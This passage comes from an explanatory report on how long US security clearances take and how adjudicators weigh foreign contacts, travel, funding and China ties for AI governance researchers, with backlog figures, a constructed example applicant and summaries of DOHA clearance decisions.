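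DCSA says it corrected its method from the start of fiscal year 2025, so the figures for 2026 should be more accurate. But GAO found that ODNI, which collects the data, had no sound process for checking it. Unexplained revisions have also continued. Jones noticed that the council changed its reported average for Secret clearances in late 2025 from 104 days to 92 between one report and the next.

ODNI also measured the wait from the day an applicant submitted the questionnaire, which left out as many as 15 days spent filling in the form and correcting it. Officials told GAO they would include this time from fiscal year 2026, but it is unclear whether the newest averages do.

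### Targets and the backlog

The council wants the whole process to take 75 days for Top Secret cases and 40 days for Secret cases. Contractor cases take, on average, more than three times the Top Secret target and almost five times the Secret one. The widest gap is in adjudication, for which Jones gives a goal of 15 days, while contractors with Top Secret cases wait 126. The council describes these as targets for the finished reform, so agencies are not yet breaking a rule by missing them.

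A 2004 law directed agencies to plan, "to the extent practical," to process clearances within 60 days. Many employers remember this as a legal deadline, but it never guaranteed that speed to an individual. Congress repealed the provision in December 2023, and the law that replaced it sets no number of days. GAO has found that agencies missed their timeliness goals for nearly every phase of the process, and that waits for a first Top Secret clearance grew from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

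DCSA has cut its backlog of investigations sharply. It had 291,200 open cases in September 2024 and 222,700 by 21 April 2025, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. The council's quarterly series, which counts somewhat differently, falls from 244,000 at the end of 2024 to 101,000 in March 2026. DCSA is also using AI to speed up some checks (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

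The backlog then began to grow again. The Performance Accountability Council's main report puts it at 121,000 cases for April to June 2026, but the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter. Much of the difference may be follow-up work on continuous vetting alerts, which tripled to 27,000 cases during the quarter. The armed forces and other agencies also sent in more requests. DCSA had hoped to cut the backlog to 80,000 cases by the end of September, but it probably missed that target.

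Faster investigations moved part of the queue to the adjudicators. Donna McLeod, a senior DCSA adviser, told the industrial security committee in March 2026 that the completed files had created a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases awaiting a decision, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes. She expected a marked improvement by the next quarter. Adjudication was still the longest phase in the contractor figures from around September, so any improvement was probably small.

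### What makes a case take longer

Waits vary widely around the average. Henderson gives the example of one applicant who gets a clearance in 90 days and another who waits 300 because of a possible problem in their background. He writes that cases involving foreign ties, money trouble, crime or drug use can take much longer than average. Because these cases pull the average up, most applicants probably wait less than the 243-day average. DCSA has the data to show the full spread but publishes only averages.

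Having lived abroad slows a case because someone has to confirm what the applicant did there. An investigator can check an address in Ohio by talking to a neighbour and searching local records, but in Beijing there may be no neighbour they can safely approach, and the local authorities may not share records. Having many foreign contacts also adds work, since each close contact can raise questions about who the person is and whom they work for. People who have studied in China report particularly long waits.

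A job that requires SCI access needs another approval after the Top Secret decision, and the published averages do not include the time this takes. Contractors complain about this step in particular. LaToya Coleman, who represents industry on the committee, said in March that the armed services' process for nominating contractors for SCI access had not improved in more than a year. The delay seems to come largely from the procedure itself. A Department of the Air Force pilot cut processing time by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work, according to Jeff Spinnanger of the Department of War.

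Polygraphs add a separate wait, because the agency must schedule an examiner. ClearanceJobs lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons many Top Secret candidates feel they wait six months to a year or longer. These delays affect anyone applying to the NSA or the CIA. Both agencies also handle their own cases, so DCSA's contractor averages are a poor guide to how long those cases take.

Paperwork mistakes are the cause of delay that applicants can control most. DCSA rejected 2.9 percent of submissions from April to June 2026, and rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. Common causes were incomplete packages, missing fingerprints and requests for the wrong level of investigation, some of which are the employer's fault. Error rates vary widely between agencies. DCSA officials told GAO they found errors in 5 percent of applications, while officials at the US Agency for International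 Development found them in half. A researcher with a long record of foreign travel has more dates and names to get right, so it makes sense to gather them before a job offer arrives.

### Interim clearances

The long averages would matter much less if every candidate quickly received an interim clearance, which gives provisional access while the investigation continues.

About 80 percent of people going through vetting can begin work before the final decision, according to the government's Performance Accountability Council. From April to June 2026, the preliminary decision averaged 24 days for the category that includes Top Secret posts and 11 days for the category that includes Secret posts.

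But a preliminary decision lets someone start a job and does not by itself let them read classified files. The 80 percent also includes many people whose jobs involve no classified information. Much of the spring jump in these decisions came from the Agriculture Department, which tripled its vetting for low-risk posts. Only about half of agencies sent in data in the latest round, and they did not all measure the same way. A new CAISI employee could start unclassified work early and still have no access to a classified benchmark.

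Contractors can get true interim access under a federal regulation, within limits that Jones sets out. The government may grant it only if no adverse information calls the person's eligibility into question. It lasts at most a year unless officials extend it. An interim Secret clearance does not cover nuclear weapons data, NATO information or communications security material. For SCI, the agency that controls the material decides whether to accept an interim clearance.

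These limits keep AI governance researchers from much of the work they want to do. An interim Secret clearance is not enough for CAISI's TS/SCI posts or for jobs at NSA and the CIA. It is more useful in a Pentagon policy office or at a contractor, where some files are Secret and a manager can withhold the rest.

The people with the longest waits may also be the least likely to get interim access. Officials decide on it before the applicant has had an interview or a chance to explain any foreign contacts, so if a form lists several close contacts in a foreign government, a cautious official has good reason to wait for the full investigation. DCSA does not publish the share of contractors who receive an interim clearance or how long the decision takes, so it is unknown how often this happens.

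Officials can also withdraw an interim clearance, and the holder cannot appeal because withdrawal does not count as a denial under the regulation. A researcher who moves across the country for a job on an interim clearance therefore takes a real risk.

### Reciprocity

Reciprocity is the rule that one agency should accept a clearance granted by another. It should allow a cleared analyst to move from the Pentagon to the Commerce Department without starting the clearance process again.

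In the spring of 2019, the Department of War took an average of 40 days to accept someone with a current clearance, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplement for the previous quarter. It took one day from 2022 until early 2026, and up to two days in the spring of 2026.

These figures cover only moves within that department. Nobody has reliable figures for the rest of the government, including moves from the Pentagon to BIS or the State Department. GAO reported in 2024 that ODNI could not tell to what extent agencies were accepting each other's clearances. In the later audit, the Treasury had submitted no reciprocity data for the quarter, although it had handled such cases. Its officials said their computer systems had trouble tracking them. ODNI is building a system to speed up moves between intelligence agencies, which suggests that its officials also see a problem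 there.

Even a valid clearance may not be enough for the new job. An agency that requires a polygraph can ask a cleared person who has never taken one to do so. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting, which runs automated checks on cleared employees, can also stop someone from moving to a new contract, as ClearanceJobs reported from the meeting around September. Industry representatives complained that they could not reliably predict when officials would resolve such cases. The usual averages do not include these delays, because the person already has a clearance.

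Reciprocity mostly helps applicants who already hold a clearance, and a researcher entering government for the first time has to compete with them. Jones, whose company runs a job board for cleared workers, often advises employers against sponsoring a newcomer for an urgent vacancy. Contractors cannot avoid the wait by clearing extra people in advance, because the regulation forbids it.

### How the wait affects a one-year fellowship

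Fellowships are a common way for AI researchers to enter government, and many last a year. Suppose a fellow needs a Top Secret clearance and the sponsor opens the case on the first day. If the process takes the contractor average of 243 days, the fellow has 122 days, or one third of the year, left for cleared work.

An interim clearance would help a great deal if it came quickly and covered the work. There is no official average wait for interim clearances, so the table uses the 24 days for a preliminary decision, which is probably optimistic.

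| What happens | Days of cleared work in a 365-day fellowship |
|---|---|
| The case opens on the first day and takes 243 days | 122 |
| The same, but the fellow gets an interim clearance after 24 days | Up to 341, with limits on what the fellow may read |
| The case opens 120 days before the first day | 242 |
| The case opens 243 days before the first day | 365 |
| The case opens on the first day but takes 300 days | 65 |

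If the fellow's main task requires SCI and the agency does not accept interim clearances for it, the cleared time falls from 341 days back to 122 or fewer. Opening the case four months ahead is more dependable, and it roughly doubles the cleared time without requiring anyone to work faster or accept more risk.

It does require the programme to choose its fellows earlier and the agency to commit to sponsoring them before they arrive. The fellow must keep another job or live on savings while waiting, and may still be denied clearance.

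A fellow can do some useful work before being cleared, including reading public material, meeting colleagues and drafting unclassified papers. In some offices, that is most of the job. The fellow may also leave with an eligibility that the next employer can use, but the office that sponsored the case gets less of the benefit.

AI companies now release new models every few months. A fellow chosen for their knowledge of one model may not see classified test results until after the company has replaced that model.

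### Effects on hiring

The wait for clearances can slow an agency that is trying to grow. In September 2026, Nick Andersen, acting director of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, told reporters that about 250 people the agency had screened and hired were waiting for their clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised to refill about 600 jobs there. These 250 people would fill about two fifths of those jobs.

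Representative James Walkinshaw, who criticises the job cuts at CISA, said that cuts and departures had left the agency with about 2,200 employees (Newsroom America, *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages*, 2026). He also said that Mullin could not tell a hearing in November how many fully onboarded employees the agency had. The clearance process slows the recovery. If each of the 250 people waited the government-wide Top Secret average of 148 days, CISA would go without about 100 person-years of work.

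Andersen did not say how many of the 250 would work on AI, but the agency shares responsibility for the classified cyber benchmark, which was due 60 days after the order of 2 June. Someone who began the clearance process that day would have finished in late October at the government-wide average, or at the end of January 2027 at the contractor average. The benchmark's first version therefore had to come almost entirely from people who already had clearances.

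Companies face a similar problem when the government suddenly needs their help. A contractor new to classified work needs an approved facility as well as cleared staff. Industry representatives told the security committee in March that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months. A small AI testing company could win a classified contract, get its first employee cleared in eight months, and still lack an approved place to do the work.

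## How are foreign contacts, travel and funding judged?

Foreign ties lengthen many clearance cases, and an ordinary career in AI governance produces many such ties. The main international AI summits have been in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a leading institute in the field, started in Oxford and runs fellowships in London, where Google DeepMind is also based. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and about 30 governments have nominated members of its advisory panel. An American can easily return from five years of work in this field with a foreign degree, a foreign pension and several dozen foreign colleagues. These examples don't establish what share of researchers have such ties.

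Adjudicators judge most foreign contacts, travel and funding under Guideline B (foreign influence) and Guideline C (foreign preference) of SEAD 4, and do not treat them as misconduct. Guideline B causes more trouble for most researchers, because making friends abroad can be enough to raise a concern under it.

### Guideline B: foreign influence

A foreign tie can be a concern because it makes someone want to help another country, or because it gives others a way to pressure them. A loyal analyst would still face a terrible choice if foreign police arrested her brother and then asked her for a file.

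The Security Executive Agent lists nine conditions that can raise the concern. Five come up often in research careers:

- contact with a relative, friend, colleague or other person who is a citizen of a foreign country or lives in one, if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation
- connections that could set a wish to help a foreign person, group or country against the duty to protect sensitive information or technology
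- sharing a home with someone, whatever their citizenship, if the relationship creates a heightened risk
- substantial business, financial or property interests abroad or in a foreign-owned business
- failure to disclose a foreign association when the rules require it

The other four cover counterintelligence information about the applicant, unauthorised association with foreign intelligence agents, signs that foreigners are trying to make the applicant vulnerable, and conduct abroad that could expose the applicant to pressure.

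The guideline also lists six mitigating conditions:

- The relationship, the country and the contact's position make it unlikely that the applicant will have to choose between foreign and US interests.
- The applicant's loyalty to the foreign side is so slight, or their ties to the United States so deep and long-standing, that they would resolve any conflict in favour of the United States.
- The contact is casual and infrequent.
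- The contact is on US government business, or the head of the agency has approved it.
- The person has promptly followed the agency's rules for reporting foreign contacts.
- The financial interests are too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

The conditions about government business and agency reporting rules mostly help people who already work for the government. They can help a State Department official who dines with a Russian diplomat as part of the job, but not a think-tank researcher at the same dinner. An applicant from outside government usually has to make a case based on which country is involved, the contact's position and the applicant's own ties to the United States.

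### What "heightened risk" means

The phrase "heightened risk" appears three times in Guideline B, but SEAD 4 never defines it. Judges hearing contractors' cases at DOHA commonly read it as a risk greater than the normal one that comes with having a relative living under a foreign government. On that reading, foreign friends and family raise the concern only if something about the country, the person or the relationship makes pressure more likely than usual.

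The country involved matters a lot. Adjudicators must consider which country the contact or interest is in, including whether that country targets Americans to get classified or sensitive information and whether it has a link to terrorism.

The same friendship can pose different risks depending on where the friend lives, even if the researcher behaves no differently. Suppose a researcher exchanges weekly messages with a former classmate who builds language models. If the classmate lives in Ottawa, it is hard to see who would use the friendship against the United States. But if the classmate lives in a country whose intelligence service recruits through personal contacts, and which can threaten the classmate's job or parents, the messages give that service a way to reach the researcher.

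The contact's job also matters. A classmate in Ottawa who joins Canada's signals intelligence agency will raise more questions than one who teaches piano.

Ties to a particular country don't automatically disqualify an applicant, and Walsh and colleagues write that "there is no country blacklist", but officials do distinguish between countries. Under the Security Executive Agent's 2017 directive *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information*, usually called SEAD 3, agencies judging the risk of a trip may consult threat lists from the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Because any doubt counts against the applicant, someone with close ties to China has far more to prove than someone with the same ties to Canada.

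### What the questionnaire asks

Most of the foreign questions on OPM's SF-86 go back seven years, but several about money and politics have no time limit. The questions about homes, jobs and education go back ten years, according to DCSA's guide to common mistakes on the form (2021).

| Subject | What the applicant must report | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, jobs and education | Every job, including unpaid internships; every school; most addresses | 10 years |
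| Foreign contacts | "Close and/or continuing" contacts with a bond to the applicant or their partner | 7 years |
| Travel | Every trip abroad except those solely on US government business | 7 years |
| Conferences | Conferences, seminars and meetings outside the United States, and any later contact with foreigners met there | 7 years |
| Advice | Advice or support to anyone associated with a foreign business or organisation | 7 years |
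| Requests from foreign officials | Any request for advice, "even informally", to the applicant or close family | 7 years |
| Foreign governments | Any contact by the applicant or close family, apart from routine visas and border crossings | 7 years |
| Job offers | Any offer of work from a foreign national | 7 years |
| Foreign benefits | Educational, medical, retirement or welfare benefits from a foreign country | 7 years, and the future |
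| Money and property | Foreign accounts, investments and real estate, including planned purchases | Ever |
| Support for others | Financial support for any foreign national | Ever |
| Politics | Voting or holding office in a foreign country | Ever |

For each trip, applicants must also report on the form any searches by border officials, encounters with the police, and contact with anyone linked to foreign intelligence or military organisations. DCSA counts even a day trip to Canada or Mexico as foreign travel.

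The question about foreign governments surprises many researchers because it sets no minimum amount of contact. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, so a five-minute conversation with one of its staff at a workshop in California is, on a literal reading, contact with a foreign government. The job-offer question is also broad, and covers an offer from a Canadian manager at a company in San Francisco, because its wording depends on the manager's citizenship rather than the employer's location.

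Answering yes to any of these questions only gives the investigator information. A single entry may decide one applicant's case, even though another applicant may list forty without raising a serious concern under Guideline B.

### Who counts as a "close and/or continuing" contact?

According to ClearanceJobs (2018), an applicant should answer yes to the form's question about foreign contacts only if four conditions are met: the contact is close, continuing or both; it is with the applicant or the applicant's spouse or live-in partner; the relationship existed within the last seven years; and it involves a bond of affection, influence, common interests or obligation. Fleeting, incidental and arm's-length contacts, such as ordinary business transactions, do not count.

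DCSA tells applicants to list foreign friends they rarely hear from if the relationship is close or continuing, so an old college friend who writes every Christmas may need to be included.

A foreign co-author who worked with the applicant every week for a year almost certainly counts as a foreign contact, because the contact continued and the two shared a research interest. But AI papers can have dozens of authors, and one who supplied a single data set and never spoke to the applicant probably doesn't count.

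A foreign **housemate** will usually count as well. Living together is continuing contact, and a shared lease creates an obligation even if the housemates aren't friends. The answer is less clear for a lodger on a separate contract who kept to their room, but listing them is safer because Guideline B treats shared living quarters as a possible concern.

Whether an applicant needs to list a former supervisor depends mainly on dates. If their last contact was nine years ago, it falls outside the reporting period. If the supervisor managed the applicant three years ago and still writes references, there is continuing contact and a bond of influence or obligation. The case is less clear if they lost touch after working together three years ago. DCSA exempts strictly professional contacts only for members of the armed forces on military duties, so a civilian should not assume that they can leave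 someone out because "we only talked about work."

Someone the applicant met once at a conference does not count as a foreign contact if the two never communicated again. If the conference was abroad, the applicant must still list the event and explain any later contact. If the person worked for a foreign government, the applicant must report the conversation under the separate question about foreign governments.

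Official guidance leaves some cases unclear. DCSA tells applicants to list people who met the test within seven years even if they have since become US citizens, while Walsh and colleagues stress in their RAND toolkit that naturalised citizens and people with dual US citizenship are not foreign nationals. Both can be right if the person naturalised during the seven years, but an applicant who reads the toolkit could easily leave that person out. Sources also differ on a partner's friends. ClearanceJobs reads the question as covering contacts that only the partner has, whereas DCSA asks for a partner's contacts only if the applicant has also had close or continuing contact with them.

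The sensible course is to ask the employer's security office, and to list the person if doubt remains. Listing an extra person takes some time, because the applicant must then give details such as the person's date of birth, address, employer and any link to a foreign government or military. Deliberately omitting someone is a separate concern under Guideline E.

Walsh and colleagues advise applicants to give the details they have about a foreign contact, explain any gaps and, in most cases, not ask the contact for the rest. This also protects applicants, because asking foreign colleagues for details such as their dates of birth would reveal that the applicant is seeking a clearance.

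The PVQ, the form that is replacing the SF-86, has a narrower question about foreign contacts. It covers five years and no longer includes "common interests" as a criterion. The criteria are affection, romance, obligations, and personal information that someone could use to influence the applicant. Applicants would no longer have to list many of their co-authors, but an investigator could still ask about them because Guideline B has not changed.

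### Foreign pay, grants and property

Under SEAD 4, foreign income or property raises a concern if it is a "substantial" interest that could expose the applicant to influence or a conflict of interest. The directive sets no dollar limit, so adjudicators have to decide what is substantial for each applicant. A London student account with £300 in it gives nobody any leverage, but a flat worth most of the applicant's savings might, particularly in a country where the government can seize it.

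The form excludes holdings in companies publicly traded on a US exchange. A former Google DeepMind researcher in London would therefore not have to list shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, but would have to list shares in a friend's private British start-up, even if worthless.

Applicants can easily overlook scholarships. The British government pays for the Marshall Scholarship, which sends Americans to study in Britain, so a recent scholar has received an educational benefit from a foreign country. The form then asks whether the benefit created any obligation to that country. For most scholars the answer is no, and the scholarship should raise no further questions.

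Applicants report paid work for a private foreign institute in their employment history. Working for a foreign government is more serious, because Guideline C lists taking or seeking such a job as a condition that may raise a security concern. In London, for example, a charity that studies AI policy is a private employer, while the AI Security Institute is part of the British state.

Work that continues after a clearance is granted falls under Guideline L (outside activities). The guideline covers paid and unpaid service to any foreign organisation, and to any organisation, including an American one, that analyses or publishes on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. An unpaid fellowship at a Washington think tank could therefore need review. The concern is resolved if the security office finds no conflict, or if the person gives up the role when told of a conflict.

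The SF-86's foreign-activities sections do not require applicants to report who funds their American employer. A researcher at a US charity with a foreign donor therefore does not need to report the donation there. But if the researcher briefed the donor's staff, that could count as advice to a foreign organisation.

### Dual citizenship, foreign passports and foreign partners

Guideline C covers conduct that suggests a preference for another country over the United States. Dual citizenship is not disqualifying by itself, and neither is using the rights that come with it. Disqualification requires an objective sign of conflict with US interests or of an attempt to hide something.

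Applying for or acquiring another citizenship is a listed condition that may raise a concern, so Walsh and colleagues slightly oversimplify when they write that dual citizenship is not disqualifying, whatever the country. The list also includes failing to report a foreign passport when required, entering or leaving the United States without using a US passport, and serving foreign interests in a way that conflicts with US national security.

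Irish citizenship held since birth through a parent is easy to explain, because SEAD 4 lists citizenship by parentage or birth as a mitigating condition when there is no other evidence of foreign preference. Someone who applied for Irish citizenship last year to work in Dublin will have to explain why, but work is a good reason, and the low security risk that Ireland poses would help.

Applicants do not have to renounce a foreign citizenship or surrender a foreign passport. Some agencies, including the Pentagon, required this before 2017, and old advice to destroy the passport still circulates. Being willing to renounce the citizenship can help if there is a conflict. Individual agencies may add their own standards, which someone with two passports should ask about before accepting an offer.

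SEAD 4 does not bar applicants who have a foreign partner. The relationship falls under Guideline B, which treats casual and infrequent contact as a mitigating condition. Contact with a partner can hardly qualify, so the applicant must rely on other conditions. The partner's country and job matter most, followed by those of the partner's family. The applicant also has more to report on the form, because its questions about foreign money, property and benefits cover spouses and live-in partners.

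### Reporting duties after the clearance

After describing their past foreign ties in the application, people with access to classified information must report new ones as they arise. Under SEAD 3, they must submit an itinerary for personal travel abroad and normally need approval before they go. They must report changes to the itinerary, and any unplanned day trips to Canada or Mexico, within five business days of returning. An agency can refuse a trip that poses an unacceptable risk, and someone who goes anyway may lose their clearance.

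Each agency sets its own rules for official travel. It can also waive advance approval for some personal trips or make the rules stricter. ODNI's briefing *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* notes that stricter rules may include prohibitions.

Cleared staff must report any continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact that involves an exchange of personal information. They need not report limited or casual public contact. After the first report, they update it only if the relationship changes significantly. The same rules apply whether two researchers become friends online or in a shared office.

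The remaining duties depend on the level of clearance.

| New event | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Personal travel abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing foreign relationships | Yes | Yes |
| Applying for foreign citizenship, or having a foreign passport | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign bank account, property or business involvement | No | Yes |
| Voting in a foreign election | No | Yes |
| Foreign housemate for more than 30 days | No | Yes |
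| Marriage or a new live-in partner | No | Yes |

A "no" means only that SEAD 3 does not separately require clearance holders at that level to report that event. For example, a Secret holder who moves in with a French partner would still have to report the relationship.

According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, the travel-reporting rules applied to more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 contractor facilities in 2021, and the Pentagon and industry acknowledged that entering thousands of trips one by one would be difficult. An AI governance researcher who used to accept an invitation to Geneva and fly three days later will first have to wait for a security officer if the trip is personal.

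### A constructed case

Anna is an invented applicant, aged 30, who was born in Ohio and has only US citizenship. She took a two-year degree in Britain on a Marshall Scholarship from 2020 to 2022, then worked for a London charity that studies AI policy. In mid-2024 she moved to Washington with her British partner, Tom, an architect. They are not married. The charity still pays her £500 a month for advice, and she has £4,000 in a British bank account and a small British pension.

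Anna attended the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi at her own expense. She also went to a workshop in Singapore. A government official there later emailed to ask for her views on a draft testing standard, and she sent back a page of notes. In December 2026, a Pentagon policy office makes her a conditional offer for a job that requires a Top Secret clearance.

| Fact | What Anna reports | Possible concern | What helps her |
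|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and scholarship | Education; a benefit from a foreign country | Little, unless she owes something in return | The scholarship is over and was open about its purpose |
| Tom | A live-in partner who is a foreign national | Pressure through a close relationship | He is an architect from an allied country |
| Tom's mother, a civil servant at Britain's Ministry of Defence | A foreign contact with a government link | Divided loyalty; a channel to a foreign government | Britain is a close ally; Anna has deep roots in Ohio |
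| Monthly pay from the charity | Current employment | A conflict with her new duties | Review by the security office, or giving up the role |
| Bank account and pension | Foreign financial interests | Financial leverage | The sums are small and routine |
| Summits and workshop | Travel; conferences; later contacts | Unreported or growing relationships | Most contacts were brief |
| The Singapore official's email | A request for advice; contact with a foreign government | Serving a foreign government's interests | It happened once, without pay, on a public subject |

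An adjudicator would probably approve Anna if she reports everything. Nothing suggests that she prefers Britain to the United States, and Guideline C does not list studying or working there for a private body as a concern. Her parents, her savings and most of her adult friendships are American, which supports the argument that she would resolve a conflict of interest in favour of the United States.

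She may still struggle with the parts of the form that require witnesses. For each address from the past three years, including her last London flat, DCSA requires someone who has been there. She must also list three social acquaintances, preferably in the United States, who between them have known her for all of the past seven years. Anna spent almost four of those years in Britain. She can probably name American classmates from the scholarship, but an applicant who had mixed only with British people would find this harder.

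Tom's mother is the least predictable part of the case. Anna sees her at Christmas and is fond of her, so Tom's mother belongs on the form. Anna doesn't know exactly what she does at the defence ministry, and probably shouldn't ask. One adjudicator might see her as a civil servant of a country that already shares intelligence with the United States. Another might want to know why a future Pentagon official has a family link to a foreign defence ministry, and ask for more investigation before deciding.

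Anna could remove the concern by resigning from the charity now, but she may then go eight months without the £500 a month while waiting for a clearance she might not get. If she keeps the role, she should disclose it, offer to stop and let the security office decide. SEAD 4 permits that, though it is uncertain whether a cautious official would grant her interim access.

Her note to Singapore is probably harmless, but she has to be able to produce it. If she deleted the email, the investigator has only her account of what a foreign government asked for and what she gave it. If the official had been Chinese, the missing note could have become the main issue in the case.

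## Can a China specialist with extensive Chinese ties be cleared?

An American who has studied and worked in China can get a clearance. Published decisions show several who did, mostly after their friendships there had lapsed. An American with parents in China will probably lose a contested case, even if the parents are ordinary people. Most working China specialists fall between these two cases because they still talk regularly to friends and co-authors in China.

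Getting cleared is difficult because of how China specialists acquire their expertise. A researcher studying how Chinese officials regulate AI usually learns Mandarin from Chinese teachers, lives in a Chinese city for a year or more, interviews officials and company staff, and writes papers with Chinese colleagues. Others learned the language from parents who still have family in China. The teachers, interviewees, colleagues, and relatives are all foreign contacts under Guideline B.

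DOHA's decisions on contractors are the best evidence of how such cases turn out. They leave out names but describe each applicant's foreign ties in detail. They cover only people who received a statement of reasons and contested it, so they omit easy approvals and people who gave up waiting.

### A policy analyst who won his case

The case closest to an AI governance researcher's is *ISCR Case No. 12-04461*, in which Judge Mark Harvey (2016) granted a clearance to a 38-year-old policy analyst at a defence contractor. The analyst was born in the United States and has no relatives in China. He moved there in 2003 to teach English and learn Chinese, stayed seven years, took a master's degree and accepted two Chinese government scholarships worth $8,700 in total.

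He had also met two people any investigator would ask about, an officer of the People's Liberation Army he got to know at university and someone from the Chinese foreign ministry he talked with briefly at a dinner in 2008. He still had two Chinese bank accounts holding less than $50 in total. He could not close them without returning to China, and he offered to make the trip if it would help.

The judge, Harvey, agreed with the government that the friendships raised a concern, because Chinese officials could pressure the analyst's friends to influence him. China's record of espionage put a heavy burden on the analyst to show otherwise. Harvey was not concerned about the scholarships, since they were open to any foreign student and carried no obligations.

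Several facts favoured the analyst. His parents, sister and wife lived in the United States, and the couple had about $450,000 there. He had disclosed his Chinese contacts, and when someone in China emailed him in 2010 asking for an introduction to his employer, he did not reply and told his security office. Most importantly, he had not communicated with anyone living in China since 2010.

This makes his case an awkward model to follow. An analyst who has spoken to nobody in China for six years is easier to clear but knows less about what is happening there. The government's delay may also have helped him. He applied in January 2011, soon after leaving China, and the government didn't send its statement of reasons until February 2016. A judge hearing the case in 2011 would have seen much more recent contact with his friends there.

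It also helped that the analyst was not of Chinese descent. The government asked Harvey to consider that Chinese intelligence tries to exploit people born in China, people with relatives there and people of Chinese descent. The analyst objected that he was none of these, and Harvey set that material aside. A Chinese American who had spent the same seven years in China could not have made that objection.

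### An engineer who lost his case

Nearly ten years later, in July 2026, the same judge refused a clearance to a mechanical engineer, finding that his ties to the United States were strong but not strong enough (Harvey, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*). The engineer, 44, was born in China, came to the United States as a student in 2006, earned a doctorate and became a citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters are also citizens. Colleagues praised him, and his employer had given him one of its highest pay rises.

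The deciding issue in the case was his parents, who live in China. His mother is a retired front-desk clerk at a local hospital. His father, who has had a stroke, was a clerk in a government agency until he retired because of a disability. The engineer texts or calls them once or twice a week, mainly about food, health and the family, and he visited in 2018, 2019, 2023 and 2024.

The engineer argued that where his parents lived was no reason to refuse him a clearance. The Chinese government had never employed him, he owned nothing in China, and he did not discuss his work with his parents. Harvey accepted all of this and wrote that the engineer's loyalty was not in question, but refused the clearance because Chinese officials could threaten the parents, or stop a benefit such as a pension, and force him to choose between protecting them and protecting the secrets he held.

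The obscurity of the engineer's parents did not help his case, because DOHA's Appeal Board does not accept it as a measure of risk. Harvey dropped the concern about the engineer's parents-in-law, who were retired farmers, because they had recently become permanent residents of the United States. The engineer could probably have done nothing more about his own parents except bring them to the United States too.

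### The burden when relatives live in China

Harvey was applying a rule that the Appeal Board has built up over two decades. In a contested case, the government must first produce substantial evidence of a tie that raises a concern, which is less than it would need to win an ordinary civil lawsuit. The applicant must then show that the tie is safe. If the tie is to relatives in a country hostile to the United States, the applicant has a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. A country is hostile for this purpose if its policies consistently threaten US national security, and the Board treats China as hostile.

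The Board applied this rule to an applicant's in-laws in DOHA's *ISCR Case No. 24-02470*. A judge had cleared a man whose wife was born in China and became an American citizen in 2022. The couple had about $400,000 in the United States and were raising a disabled child. He spoke no Chinese, and her parents spoke no English. The Board reversed the decision in February 2026, on the principle that people normally care about their spouse's close family, even when they share no language.

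The wife cut video calls with her parents from every week or two to about once a month because she feared that her husband would lose his job. The Board gave the couple little credit for this, since her feelings for her parents had not changed and she had reduced the calls to help his case. An applicant who stops phoning relatives after applying therefore gains very little.

Earlier judges were sometimes more lenient. In *ISCR Case No. 18-02408*, Matchinski (2019) cleared a lifelong US resident whose wife had family in China, because he was not close to her relatives. The 2026 ruling weakens that argument if an applicant's wife is close to her family.

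The Board's concern is reasonable, because people do give up secrets to protect those they love, and good character does not remove the temptation. But under the rule, an applicant's own record counts for little, because the risk lies in what Chinese officials might do. The rule probably also excludes a large share of the Americans who speak the best Chinese, many of whom learned it from their families.

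### Friends, tutors and co-authors

A China specialist without relatives there has a better chance of being cleared. In *ISCR Case No. 09-04073*, Judge Carol Ricciardello (2010) cleared an American-born linguist who had taught at three Chinese universities and later spent several months in China studying with private tutors. The government objected to his ties to five of those tutors, one of them a Communist Party member, and to five former students, two former colleagues and several friends. He had listed two of the students on his form because he thought they might work for the Chinese state, one as a teacher and the other as a water-meter reader.

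Ricciardello found that these contacts raised the risk only marginally. Most had faded to an occasional email, and she accepted that nobody can master a language without talking to the people who speak it. The linguist had listed all his Chinese contacts, with the date and type of the last communication. He had also told his company's security manager about a woman who started a conversation with him in a bookshop café and asked over dinner whether he held a clearance. The judge praised him for it. A year later, in *ISCR Case No. 08-06473*, Goldstein (2011) cleared someone with business contacts, an old friend and a small bank account in China.

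Relations between the two countries have worsened since then, so recent decisions are a better guide. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (June 2026), Judge Charles Hale cleared a Spanish-born technology professor who had founded American companies with two Chinese former doctoral students. By then one student had left the first company, and the other had reduced the professor's stake in the second from 30 percent to 5. The professor had travelled to China only for scientific conferences, most recently in 2019. Hale accepted that a leading scientist will always have foreign contacts and contrasted the case with one where the applicant had close family abroad.

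A refusal from the previous month should worry academics more. Cefola (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00974*, denied a clearance to a Chinese-born software supervisor whose mother, brother and other relatives lived in China, and who had bought her house with $1 million from the brother. Those ties alone would probably have led to a refusal. But the judge also counted a friend from junior high school against her. The friend was an official of the teachers' union at a Chinese university, and the two exchanged messages about once a month.

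The Chinese university had a partnership with an American one in fields including AI and semiconductors, and the US government had linked the partnership to blacklisted organisations and military suppliers. The supervisor had earned her degree at the Chinese university in the 1990s. Cefola did not object to the degree, because the supervisor had left about 20 years before the concerns arose.

On this reasoning, a current friendship with someone at a suspect university can matter more than an old degree from it. Many Chinese AI researchers work at universities that also do military research, so a co-author there could raise the same concern. But this is only one decision, in a case where the supervisor chose not to have a hearing and submitted no character references, and a judge might treat a purely professional contact more leniently.

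According to Harvey, the Appeal Board has also counted contact every two or three months as frequent. By that standard, a researcher who messages a former classmate every month cannot easily describe the friendship as casual and infrequent.

### How often do China cases fail?

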